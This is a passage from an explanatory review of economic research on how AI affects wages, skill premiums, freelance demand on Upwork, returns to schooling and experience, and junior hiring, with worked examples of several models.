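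*h*′ = (1 − *δ*)*h* + Σₖ *ℓ*ₖ *g*ₖ exp(−*λg*ₖ)

Here *h* is the worker's current skill and *h*′ is next year's. A fraction *δ* of the skill fades each year. She spends a share *ℓ*ₖ of her time on task *k*, and *g*ₖ is the amount by which the task's requirement exceeds her skill, or zero if she is already good enough. She learns most from tasks that are somewhat beyond her. If a task is much too hard, she learns little from it, and *λ* determines how fast the benefit declines.

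If a document specialist lost her best task and spent the whole day with clients instead, her skill with them would therefore rise above 1, unless the work was too difficult for her to learn.

But AI can also slow learning. Besides automating tasks and speeding workers up, it can reduce the skill a task requires, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. People who were not skilled enough for a task can then do it, but fewer tasks challenge them, and average skill falls in the projections.

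In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of workers' time and can automate 22 percent of tasks. They project that average wages rise by 28 percent and that the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent. The wage gain depends much more on how quickly less skilled workers adopt AI than the narrowing of pay does. When the projection allows for slower adoption by these workers, the average gain shrinks to 0.3 percent, but the ratio still falls by 15 percent.

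The two models differ on why AI changes relative pay. In Althoff and Reichardt's, automation hardly affects it, and simplification accounts for most of the change. In Freund and Mann's, automation alone creates winners and losers by changing the weights of tasks. One likely reason is that they describe skills differently. Althoff and Reichardt's five broad skills capture few differences between colleagues, since even a contract lawyer and a novelist might both score high on verbal ability. Freund and Mann's 38 skills can capture such differences, but Freund and Mann have to infer workers' skills. Test scores are firmer evidence about a person, but they are too coarse to show how differently two lawyers would fare.

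The two papers also differ somewhat on analytical work. Althoff and Reichardt project that verbal skills lose the most value while mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Freund and Mann use a single analytical category, which may hide the difference between the two kinds of skill.

In both models, outcomes depend on whether AI happens to suit the skills a person already has. Althoff and Reichardt find that the projected gains vary most among older workers, only some of whom have skills and jobs that fit the new demand. Older workers also have fewer years to benefit from retraining.

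Althoff and Reichardt observed some evidence of simplification in American job advertisements, using Autor and Thompson's vocabulary method to score the expertise that employers asked for. Before 2022, expertise requirements in the occupations they expected AI to simplify most followed the same trend as in other occupations. Requirements then fell relative to those other occupations, and by early 2026 the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but employers may also have started using AI to write advertisements, which could change the vocabulary without changing the job. The advertisements also don't show what happened to the pay of existing specialists.

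### When AI affects only some tasks

In all these models, it matters whether a worker has other work to do once AI takes over a task. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators, whom automatic switching displaced, with academic economists. A tool that files expense reports would give economists more time for the rest of their work, so demand for them might hold steady or rise.

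Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this using data on listed American companies, mainly from 2014 to 2023. They searched online profiles for employees who built AI systems for their own firms, and used a language model to extract what each system was for. They matched these uses to tasks with similar descriptions. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, AI for detecting fraud and forecasting was close to the work of accountants and auditors. At the retailer Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains was closer to the work of purchasing managers.

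For each occupation in each firm, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks to AI and how unevenly that exposure was spread across the tasks. They call the second measure concentration, but it describes which tasks AI affects, not how concentrated a worker's skills are. If AI could do a third of every task in one occupation, and all of one task but none of two others in another, the two occupations would have the same average exposure. But only workers in the second could switch to tasks that AI can't do.

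When an occupation's average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When exposure was one standard deviation more uneven across its tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent. Hampole and colleagues tested whether AI caused these changes by using the fact that firms tend to hire from the same universities year after year. When those universities began to produce more AI graduates, the firms that usually hired from them could adopt AI more cheaply, whether or not those firms were already growing.

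This is the best observed evidence here that workers can shift their effort when AI takes over part of a job. But it comes mostly from the years before generative AI and covers the number of jobs, not individual workers' pay, so it cannot confirm Freund and Mann's further claim that people who are good at the remaining tasks gain while their colleagues lose.

Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, employment in highly exposed occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. But these highly paid occupations are more common in firms that adopt AI, and after accounting for those firms' growth, Hampole and colleagues estimate that the occupations' share of total employment rose slightly.

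## When AI narrows the gap between novices and experts

AI can make a skill less valuable without taking over any task. A customer-support agent whose software suggests replies still deals with every customer, but a new agent may now do almost as well as a veteran. Althoff and Reichardt's simplification works this way. Employers and clients who notice that workers' results have become more alike may stop paying extra for experience and hire whoever is cheaper, which economists call commoditisation.

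Researchers have good evidence that AI can narrow differences in output between novices and experts. It is harder to establish whether buyers then value skill less, and even harder to establish whether experts' pay falls as a result.

### The early experiments

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online review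 of such studies, the model had learned how the best agents worked, and its suggestions shared those methods with everyone else.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. A larger experiment with 758 management consultants had a similar result, though using AI made their answers worse on a task beyond its ability.

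These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults did the same workplace task, some of them with a randomly assigned AI assistant. The assistant removed three quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. In a later exercise without AI, the more educated group still did better. The less educated group could produce more with AI but had not caught up in skill, so an employer who needs staff to work without AI would still have a reason to pay more educated workers more.

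### Why employers may pay less for interchangeable workers

None of this explains how a smaller difference in output would affect pay. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, offer a theory. In their model, a worker still performs every task in the job, but the employer can standardise some tasks so that the result depends on its technology instead of on the worker. Coffee from a skilled barista depends on the barista, while coffee from an automatic machine is much the same whoever presses the button. A job's output is

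*A* = *z*ˢ *ω*¹⁻ˢ

Here *z* is the quality of the employer's technology, *ω* is how good the worker is at this job, and *s* is the share of tasks the employer has standardised.

Suppose *z* is 4, a strong worker has an *ω* of 4 and a weak worker has an *ω* of 1. With nothing standardised, they produce 4 and 1. If the employer standardises half the tasks, the weak worker produces 2, and if it standardises three quarters, 2.8. The strong worker is just as skilled and still produces 4, but her output has gone from four times the weak worker's to only 1.4 times.

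An employer in this position can accept weaker applicants and fill vacancies faster, so it doesn't need to pay as much to attract people. Fukui and colleagues show that once a firm with very good technology has standardised enough, further standardisation raises its output per worker but lowers its average wage. In their model, pay falls because employers gain bargaining power, which they wouldn't have in a perfectly competitive labour market, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model it falls because lower entry requirements let more people into the occupation.

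The effect could be large. When Fukui and colleagues fit the model to American data, firms with at least 10,000 employees raise *s* from 0.5 to about 0.63. Output per worker at these firms rises by more than 25 percent and wages fall by about 8 percent. The largest firms' pay premium over the smallest drops from more than 50 percent to about 30 percent. The actual premium fell from almost 60 percent in the 1980s to about 20 percent in the 2010s. This shows only that standardisation could explain the drop. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, points out that better working conditions or closer monitoring might also explain it, and asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more.

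The theory also depends on several conditions. Workers' share of output falls when the firms with the best technology standardise more than the rest. If all firms are alike and all standardise, the share stays the same, because McDonald's can replace its staff more easily but they can also move more easily to Burger King. The job must also outlast the worker, as it does when a firm owns a machine or shop that somebody has to run. If an unfilled job loses its value, the firm gains nothing from being able to find a replacement, and workers' share rises with standardisation instead.

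The theory's main limitation when applied to narrow experts is that it assumes workers start out identical and differ only in how well they happen to suit a given job. It predicts a firm's average wage, but not how the firm divides pay between stronger and weaker staff. It therefore explains how employers could gain power over everyone they hire, but not why the premium for expertise would shrink. Fukui and colleagues also take their examples from fast food, warehouses and call centres with scripted answers, not from generative AI.

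### What clients look for on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for commoditisation among freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. They collected the profiles of 49,610 freelancers who won work in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

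Siddiq and Zhang divided each profile into four parts: self-presentation (mainly the freelancer's title, description and list of skills), credentials (education, past jobs and work samples), reputation (ratings and comments from earlier clients, and Upwork's badges) and hourly rate. Because most of a profile is text, they used a language model to turn each written part into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. They therefore didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered.

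For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model that predicts from a profile how much work its owner will win. To measure what each part contributes, they fitted the model with all 16 possible combinations of the four parts. A freelancer's score for credentials is the average change in her predicted demand when the model takes her credentials into account. Such scores, called Shapley values, add up exactly:

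predicted demand = average demand + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes over the same period in fields where earlier researchers thought a language model could greatly speed up the work, such as translation, with changes in fields where they thought it could not, such as audio production. The table shows how the most exposed field changed relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release.

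| | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Score for self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Score for credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Score for reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three skill signals together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Score for price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that skill signals became about 7.8 percent less important and price about 1.1 percent more important. The 7.8 percent is weaker evidence than it seems because the scores have to add up to predicted demand. When demand falls by about 7 percent, the scores must fall by about as much in total, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also reveals its owner's trade. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, and the score for self-presentation falls even if clients care as much as ever about how good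 a translator is.

The rise in the score for price is more informative because it runs against the general decline. But the main model fits one relationship between price and demand for the whole website. If freelancers in exposed fields were already cheaper, a general shift towards cheaper freelancers would explain part of the rise. A model that can treat fields differently gave a similar result, so such a shift probably doesn't explain all of it.

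### Two tests for commoditisation

Price could also matter more because clients have begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. Work would then shift towards expensive freelancers, whereas commoditisation would shift it towards cheap ones. To test this, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into a more expensive and a less expensive half. The expensive half used to win more contracts. Its lead shrank by 3.2 percent more in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last year of the data, the difference grew to 7.9 percent and became statistically significant.

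They also grouped freelancers by how much skill signals had raised demand for their work before ChatGPT. If clients now see freelancers as interchangeable, those with strong signals should lose more of their lead in exposed fields. Those freelancers did lose more, by 6.2 percent over the whole period and 10.3 percent in the last year.

Both results fit commoditisation, but neither is convincing alone. Exposure varies only by field, and there are just 102 fields. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure ratings among the fields 2,000 times to see how often random ratings would give results as large as the real ones. For the last year, this happened 17 percent of the time in the test of skill signals and 12 percent in the test of prices. Only 0.5 percent of the shuffles matched both results at once, so the combined evidence is stronger.

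Measuring demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts may also produce part of the narrowing. If one freelancer averages nine contracts a quarter, another averages one, and both lose 10 percent of their work, the gap between them on this measure falls from 1.61 to 1.57. The leader appears to have lost ground even though both lost the same share. In about half of the quarterly records, the freelancer has no contracts and so has none to lose. Because demand fell most in exposed fields, these effects would make leads appear to shrink most there.

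All the profiles come from one snapshot in March 2026, so they aren't exactly what clients saw in earlier years. Siddiq and Zhang could reconstruct reputations from dated contracts, but freelancers may have rewritten their descriptions since, and anyone who had closed an account is missing. Prices are less of a problem because the rates freelancers posted in 2026 correlated closely (0.85) with their hourly earnings before ChatGPT.

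UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* notes that the study cannot fully separate a change in how clients judge freelancers from a change in the jobs they post. If clients with demanding projects left and those with small, simple ones stayed, price would matter more even if no client had changed their mind about skill.

Another possibility is that skill still matters but clients have more trouble recognising it, since AI can write anyone an impressive profile. Siddiq and Zhang think this can't be the full explanation because the scores for credentials and reputation fell too, and AI can't easily produce a degree or years of good reviews. Their argument is weakened because the scores don't measure only how clients tell freelancers apart.

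### Larger losses among top freelancers

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), an earlier study of the same website, examined whether success protects freelancers from AI. It followed about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, proofreaders and copy editors won 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

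Being good at the work did not protect freelancers from losing jobs. Jobs fell by 1.7 percent for writers without Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and by about 4 percent for writers with it. Writers who had higher rates, higher past earnings or better success records also had larger losses. The pattern is less consistent for designers, for whom neither the badge nor the hourly rate made a clear difference. The number of jobs a freelancer had completed made no clear difference in either group.

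In their paper, Hui and colleagues call the evidence of larger losses among top freelancers "suggestive". They state the finding more firmly in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, where they suggest that clients see less reason to pay for a strong reputation when cheaper freelancers can produce similar work with AI. The paper also says that top freelancers may do different kinds of jobs that AI replaces more easily, or may have lost work because they kept their prices high. Without data on job postings or on who used AI, the researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

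Hui and colleagues use a scale that behaves much like Siddiq and Zhang's, and the typical freelancer in their data had no new job in most months. Successful freelancers had more work to lose, so their larger losses on this scale may not be a larger share of their work. The study is good evidence that skill didn't protect freelancers from AI, but weaker evidence that the best freelancers fared worst.

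The losses among designers also show a weakness in Siddiq and Zhang's comparison. The exposure ratings they use cover only language models, with graphic design scored at 0 and software development at 0.05. But image generators had already taken work from designers, and AI now writes a great deal of code. Siddiq and Zhang therefore counted some affected freelancers as unaffected, which could hide part of the change they were looking for.

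### From freelance contracts to employment

If AI commoditises skilled work, the effect should show up early on Upwork. A client there buys one well-defined piece of work, compares many candidates and can choose someone else next time. An employer usually hires a person for a bundle of tasks, learns how good her work is over years and may depend on what she knows about the firm. For such reasons, Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to ordinary jobs. Fukui and colleagues' theory doesn't fit Upwork well, since a one-off contract ends with the work and leaves no vacancy to refill. The freelance studies can test whether buyers treat workers as interchangeable, but not whether employers use this to hold down wages.

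Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, drawing on research with Seyed Hosseini, reports that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt generative AI, relative to firms that don't, while senior employment hardly changes. This early evidence is the opposite of what we might expect if AI made juniors nearly as good as seniors, since employers could then save money by replacing seniors with juniors. However, firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. The timing of the wider decline in hiring is also disputed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

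Inequality can thus grow even as differences in output shrink. Suppose a veteran support agent resolves ten problems an hour and a novice six, and AI raises these rates to eleven and nine. If the company pays by the problem, the veteran's lead in pay shrinks from 67 percent to 22 percent. But if customers have no more problems than before, the company needs fewer agents. It may stop hiring novices, who still cost more to train and supervise. Veterans then keep their jobs and perhaps their pay, while the novices it would have hired earn nothing there. Experiments don't measure this effect because they hold the task and the group of workers fixed.

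### When stronger workers gain more

AI doesn't always narrow differences in output. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, argues that weaker workers catch up provided they use the tool and are given a well-defined task that it can do. An experiment by Otis and colleagues in Kenya had no such task. They gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners access to an AI mentor through WhatsApp and let them ask whatever they liked. On average, it made no difference to their businesses. But the owners who had been doing well increased their revenues by more than 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

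A support agent with a suggested reply already has the customer's question and can often send the suggestion as it is. The Kenyan owners had to work out what was wrong with their business, ask about it and decide which advice to follow, and a poor choice could cost them money. Programmers who delegate work to AI agents may face similar demands. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes a June 2026 analysis by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The more expertise a user showed, the more the agent accomplished per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. The tasks weren't randomly assigned, so experts may also have picked projects that suited the agent better.

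Even when the task is fixed, AI's effect on the gap depends on which skills workers lack. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* models workers who do each part of a job themselves or hand it to a machine. Suppose output is the geometric mean of skill at drafting and skill at judgement, as in the earlier example of the two lawyers. One worker scores 1 at drafting and 9 at judgement and produces 3, while another scores 4 and 1 and produces 2. If AI can draft at level 4, the first worker's output doubles to 6 and the second gains nothing. If instead the stronger worker scored 4 at both skills and the weaker scored 1 at both, AI that drafts at level 2 would help only the weaker one. Support work and short writing tasks probably resemble this second case, because people who do them badly tend to lack the skill that AI supplies.

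The workers who gain most from AI aren't necessarily those who know the field best. *Generative AI and Productivity Divide* describes an experiment in which people at about the level of early-career professionals studied an unfamiliar technical subject, some of them with a language model. Their skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted how much it helped, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Those who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Since the participants were learning the subject, the experiment can't show how much AI would have helped an established expert.

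Users' own reports don't clearly show whether AI narrows or widens the gap. AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?* cites an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users of its Claude models in which the highest and lowest earners reported the largest gains. Low earners often said AI let them take on tasks that had been out of their reach.

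## Knowledge from study and knowledge from practice

A newly qualified accountant knows the tax rules. A colleague with ten years' experience also notices when a figure looks wrong, often before she can say why. Economists call knowledge such as the tax rules codified, because people can write it down and teach it. The ability to spot a wrong figure is practice-based, or tacit, knowledge, which workers gain by doing the job and find hard to put into words.

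AI models learn mostly from written material, so they may make codified knowledge widely available while knowledge from practice stays scarce. AI could therefore lower the value of what experts studied and raise the value of what they learned on the job. Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses this distinction in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* to explain why AI seems to help some workers and replace others. Davis found that greater AI exposure went with weaker wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, the Dallas Express reports.

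But occupations differ in many other ways. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) instead compares people within the same occupation who have different amounts of schooling and experience.

### A model with two kinds of knowledge

In their model, schooling gives a worker a stock of codified knowledge *E*, and experience gives her a stock of practice-based knowledge *T*. AI supplies further codified knowledge *M*, which she can use exactly as if she had learned it herself. Her output is

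*Y* = *Q* [*α*(*E* + *M*)ʳ + (1 − *α*)*T*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ

*Q* covers whatever affects everyone in the occupation alike, such as demand, and *α* is the weight of codified knowledge. The exponent *r*, which is always below 1, describes how easily one kind of knowledge can substitute for the other. If *r* is negative, the two are complements, and a worker who is short of one can't make up for it with plenty of the other.

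Suppose *r* is −1, both kinds have equal weight, *Q* is 1 and AI supplies 8 units of codified knowledge. Three workers would then produce the following:

| | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Much schooling, much practice (*E* = 4, *T* = 4) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Little schooling, much practice (*E* = 2, *T* = 4) | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Much schooling, little practice (*E* = 4, *T* = 2) | 2.7 | 3.4 |

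All three produce more with AI, but the lead from schooling shrinks from 50 to 5 percent because both experienced workers can draw on the same 8 units. The lead from practice grows from 50 to 75 percent.

In this model, AI lowers the value of schooling whatever *r* is, because the model pools human and machine knowledge. Experience gains value only if knowledge from study and knowledge from practice are complements. If output were the geometric mean of the two (*r* = 0), AI would leave the lead from practice unchanged, and if they were closer substitutes, AI would shrink it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that the two are complements and do not test this separately.

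They also assume that AI supplies only codified knowledge, though they acknowledge that other economists have built models in which it supplies tacit knowledge. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had learned from the best agents' chats, so it passed on some of the practical knowledge recorded in them. The assumption is therefore less safe where experts do more of their work in writing.

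Complementarity alone would raise the return to experience at every stage of a career. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore add a term for experience that becomes obsolete, such as a lawyer's mastery of a search system that nobody uses any more:

ln *w* = *a* + ln *F* − *Ω*(*A*) *q*(*X*)

Here *w* is the worker's pay, *a* is common to everyone in the occupation, and *F* is the production function above without *Q*. After *X* years of work she has a stock *q*(*X*) of know-how tied to older methods, and AI of capability *A* has destroyed a fraction *Ω*(*A*) of its value. One more year of experience then raises her pay, in proportional terms, by

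*θ g*(*X*) − *Ω*(*A*) *q*′(*X*)

where *θ* is the share of output that comes from practice-based knowledge, *g*(*X*) is how fast that knowledge is growing, and *q*′(*X*) is the amount of outdated know-how that the year adds. People learn fastest when they are new, so AI's boost to *θ* helps most early on. Later, a further year teaches little new judgement, and obsolescence can outweigh the boost. The added term permits a fall in the return to late-career experience but doesn't require one. Finding such a fall therefore doesn't show that obsolescence caused it.

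### The test on American wages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used data from January 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. They used an AI exposure index from before ChatGPT to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, cleaners and waiters. Their difference-in-differences analysis compares changes in the wage gain from an extra year of schooling or experience, rather than changes in wages themselves.

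The results are in log points, which are 100 times the difference in the natural logarithm of pay. Small values are close to percentages. For example, 7.5 log points is 7.8 percent.

In exposed occupations, the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.48 log points before ChatGPT's release to 6.94 after it. In the least exposed occupations, it barely changed, from 1.70 to 1.71. The return in exposed occupations therefore fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed ones. Between two people in the same exposed occupation, four more years of schooling was associated with about 35 percent higher pay before the release and about 32 percent after.

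The return to experience changed by different amounts over a career. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the change after *X* years as

*δ*₁ + 2(*X* − 15)*δ*₂

which is a straight line. Another year of experience came to add 0.26 log points more than before for someone three years out of school, and 0.12 log points less for someone twenty-five years out. The line crosses zero at about eighteen years. This date isn't precise, because more flexible curves put it anywhere between thirteen and nineteen years, though they keep the early rise and the late fall.

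A placebo test applies the same method where it should find nothing. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues pretended that ChatGPT had come out in January 2020 and used only data up to 2021, they found almost no change in the return to schooling or the return to experience. They also compared the least exposed quarter of occupations with the next quarter up, neither of which AI should have affected much. The return to schooling fell by 0.49 log points, nearly as much as in the main comparison, while the return to experience did not change. They discount the fall because the gap between these two groups had already been narrowing before 2022, whereas the gap in the main comparison had been steady. That is a fair reply, but the test still shows that comparing groups with different levels of education can produce a fall of this size without AI.

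The result also depends on assumptions about the pay of very high earners, which the survey doesn't record exactly. In April 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, the Census Bureau changed how it fills in the missing figures. This affects 11.5 percent of workers in exposed occupations and only 0.7 percent in the others. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these wages as lying somewhere above a known minimum and use a statistical model for the rest. If they use the Census Bureau's figures instead, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. They consider this check too harsh because it gives every top earner in a month the same wage regardless of schooling. When they apply the old cap to the whole period, the fall is 0.53, so the change of rule probably didn't create the result.

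The early-career finding holds under both treatments of high earners but is weaker in other checks. With a different, widely used index of AI exposure, the return to schooling still falls by 0.42 log points, but the early rise in the return to experience drops to 0.06 and could be due to chance. A theory about written knowledge should also fit best for AI that handles language. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured exposure to language models alone, they found the early rise in the return to experience but no clear fall in the return to schooling. The return to schooling fell more with exposure to image generators, which the theory doesn't explain.

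### What schooling and experience leave out

Years of schooling are a rough measure of codified knowledge. The measure treats an engineering degree and a literature degree as equal, and it leaves out what people read after they leave school. It also includes some practical learning, as when trainee doctors examine patients. Employers may pay for a degree partly because it suggests that an applicant is able and persistent. If AI gave employers another way to judge applicants, the return to schooling would fall even if the knowledge remained just as useful.

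The measure of experience is a worker's age minus years of schooling minus six. A nurse who becomes a programmer at forty starts her new job with nearly twenty years of measured experience, and time spent raising children counts as much as time at work.

The research provides evidence on whether employers in exposed occupations now pay relatively more for study or for time at work. It provides little evidence on whether they pay more for depth or breadth, because neither number measures narrow expertise. Someone who has spent twenty years on shipping insurance has the same experience on this scale as a colleague who changed field every four years over the same period.

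### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) gives the full evidence for the drop in junior employment that Lichtinger summarised. The May 2026 version uses online résumés to track employment at 281,111 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up only 3.7 percent of the firms but accounted for about 16 percent of the jobs.

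Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, by about 9 percent relative to the others after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Junior employment fell because adopters hired far fewer juniors. They didn't dismiss more juniors, and fewer left than before.

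The experiments in which AI helped novices most are compatible with this, because firms, unlike experimenters, give juniors and seniors different tasks. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do. It also makes juniors faster at their remaining tasks, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer of them. Juniors benefit only if AI lets them take over some work from seniors, which it may do.

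To check this, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. In advertisements for juniors, tasks that AI can do disappeared faster at firms that had adopted AI than at other firms, though the difference is only borderline significant. There was no such difference in advertisements for seniors. They also found no measurable shift of typical senior tasks to juniors. The model holds each firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any juniors a firm might hire because AI helped it grow.

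### Lower starting pay and a steeper climb

Starting pay has also fallen most in jobs exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 10th in American finance, information, professional services and other mainly office-based industries. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7 percent in the more exposed jobs relative to the less exposed ones, and starting pay by 10.8 percent. A government survey of all employees, not just new ones, showed a smaller relative fall of 4.9 percent in 2025 and no detectable change in employment.

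Starting pay fell by 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones. In senior positions the estimated fall was small enough to be due to chance. Juniors over forty lost at least as much as younger ones, so the losses seem to depend on rank, not youth. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result because it uses starting wages that Revelio, a data company, estimated from job titles, locations and other information. Azar and colleagues do not repeat it with advertised wages.

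Low starting pay is consistent with the finding that early experience has become more valuable, because the return to experience is the gap between a new worker's pay and an experienced worker's. That gap can widen when starting pay falls. If starting pay drops from $30 an hour to $28 and pay after ten years drops from $40 to $39, both workers are worse off, but ten years of experience now adds $11 an hour instead of $10.

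Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimates have this shape. They find that a worker in an exposed occupation with sixteen years of schooling and fifteen of experience earns about 3.2 log points less than if her pay had kept up with that of the comparison group. Following their estimated curve from that point in both directions gives these figures for other workers with the same schooling:

| Years since leaving school | Change in pay (log points) | Change in what another year adds (log points) |
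|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.9 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −5.1 | +0.26 |
| 15 | −3.2 | +0.05 |
| 25 | −3.5 | −0.12 |

Experienced graduates have lost pay, but beginners have lost more, so the premium for experience has grown early in the career. This weakens the case for complementarity. The losses are consistent with the model, which makes no prediction about the overall level of pay. But the premium would also have grown if employers had simply cut starting pay and judgement had become no more useful.

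A steeper rise in pay also helps only workers who can get started and keep advancing. Azar and colleagues found that workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to move straight to another employer. The yearly rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the share who left work for a longer period did not clearly change. Changing employers is an important way to get a raise. Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to leave in response to low pay, which gives employers more room to hold wages down. Fukui and colleagues' theory of commoditisation predicts a similar gain in employers' power, for a different reason. Azar and colleagues cannot tell whether AI reduced demand for these workers, made employers choosier or left workers with fewer other jobs to go to.

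### Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

The leading alternative explanation, which Iscenko and Curto Millet favour, is the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Adopters were mostly large firms, and about a quarter were in the information sector, so these events could have affected them more than other firms.

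To rule this out, Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm. They also allow each industry to treat juniors and seniors differently over time. The fall is still about 9 percent, and they find no sign that junior employment at adopters reacts differently to unexpected changes in interest rates. These checks make a general downturn an unlikely explanation, but they are less effective at ruling out that large, fast-growing firms had hired too many juniors in particular and would have stopped hiring them anyway.

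The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, average junior employment across all firms levelled off in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. Junior employment at adopters began to decline relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023, when most adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to introduce AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those managers expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. A second comparison, based on the date of each firm's first such advertisement, fits the AI explanation better. It shows no significant difference in the two years before that date and an 8 percent fall in junior employment two years after it.

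Remote work could also explain the fall in wages, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. When Azar and colleagues account for how often employers in each occupation offered remote work before ChatGPT, their wage results change little. However, in the government survey, the fall shrinks to about a quarter of its size if they drop the weights that make high- and low-exposure jobs more comparable. They write that their checks rule out remote work and the business cycle, but acknowledge elsewhere that other shocks to exposed jobs remain possible.

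Several researchers have found little or no effect of AI on employment or earnings. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Chandar and the Financial Times each found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment using five measures of exposure and found a significant difference with only two of them, and it was small. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official pay records and ruled out average effects on earnings of more than 1 percent.

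The employment results conflict less than they seem to. Adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, so a 9 percent fall at those firms would reduce overall junior employment by only about 1 percent, or not at all if other firms hired the people adopters turned away. A household survey could easily miss such a change. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with falling pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that gains at one stage of a career may cancel out losses at another, but their own estimates for American graduates show losses at every stage. Denmark may differ from the United States, or workers who use chatbots may fare about as well as colleagues in the same occupation who do not.

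The evidence that adopters hired fewer juniors is fairly strong, and Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Swedish research that found a similar decline among workers aged 22 to 25. It is less clear how much of the decline reflects work that AI already does.

### Who trains the next experts

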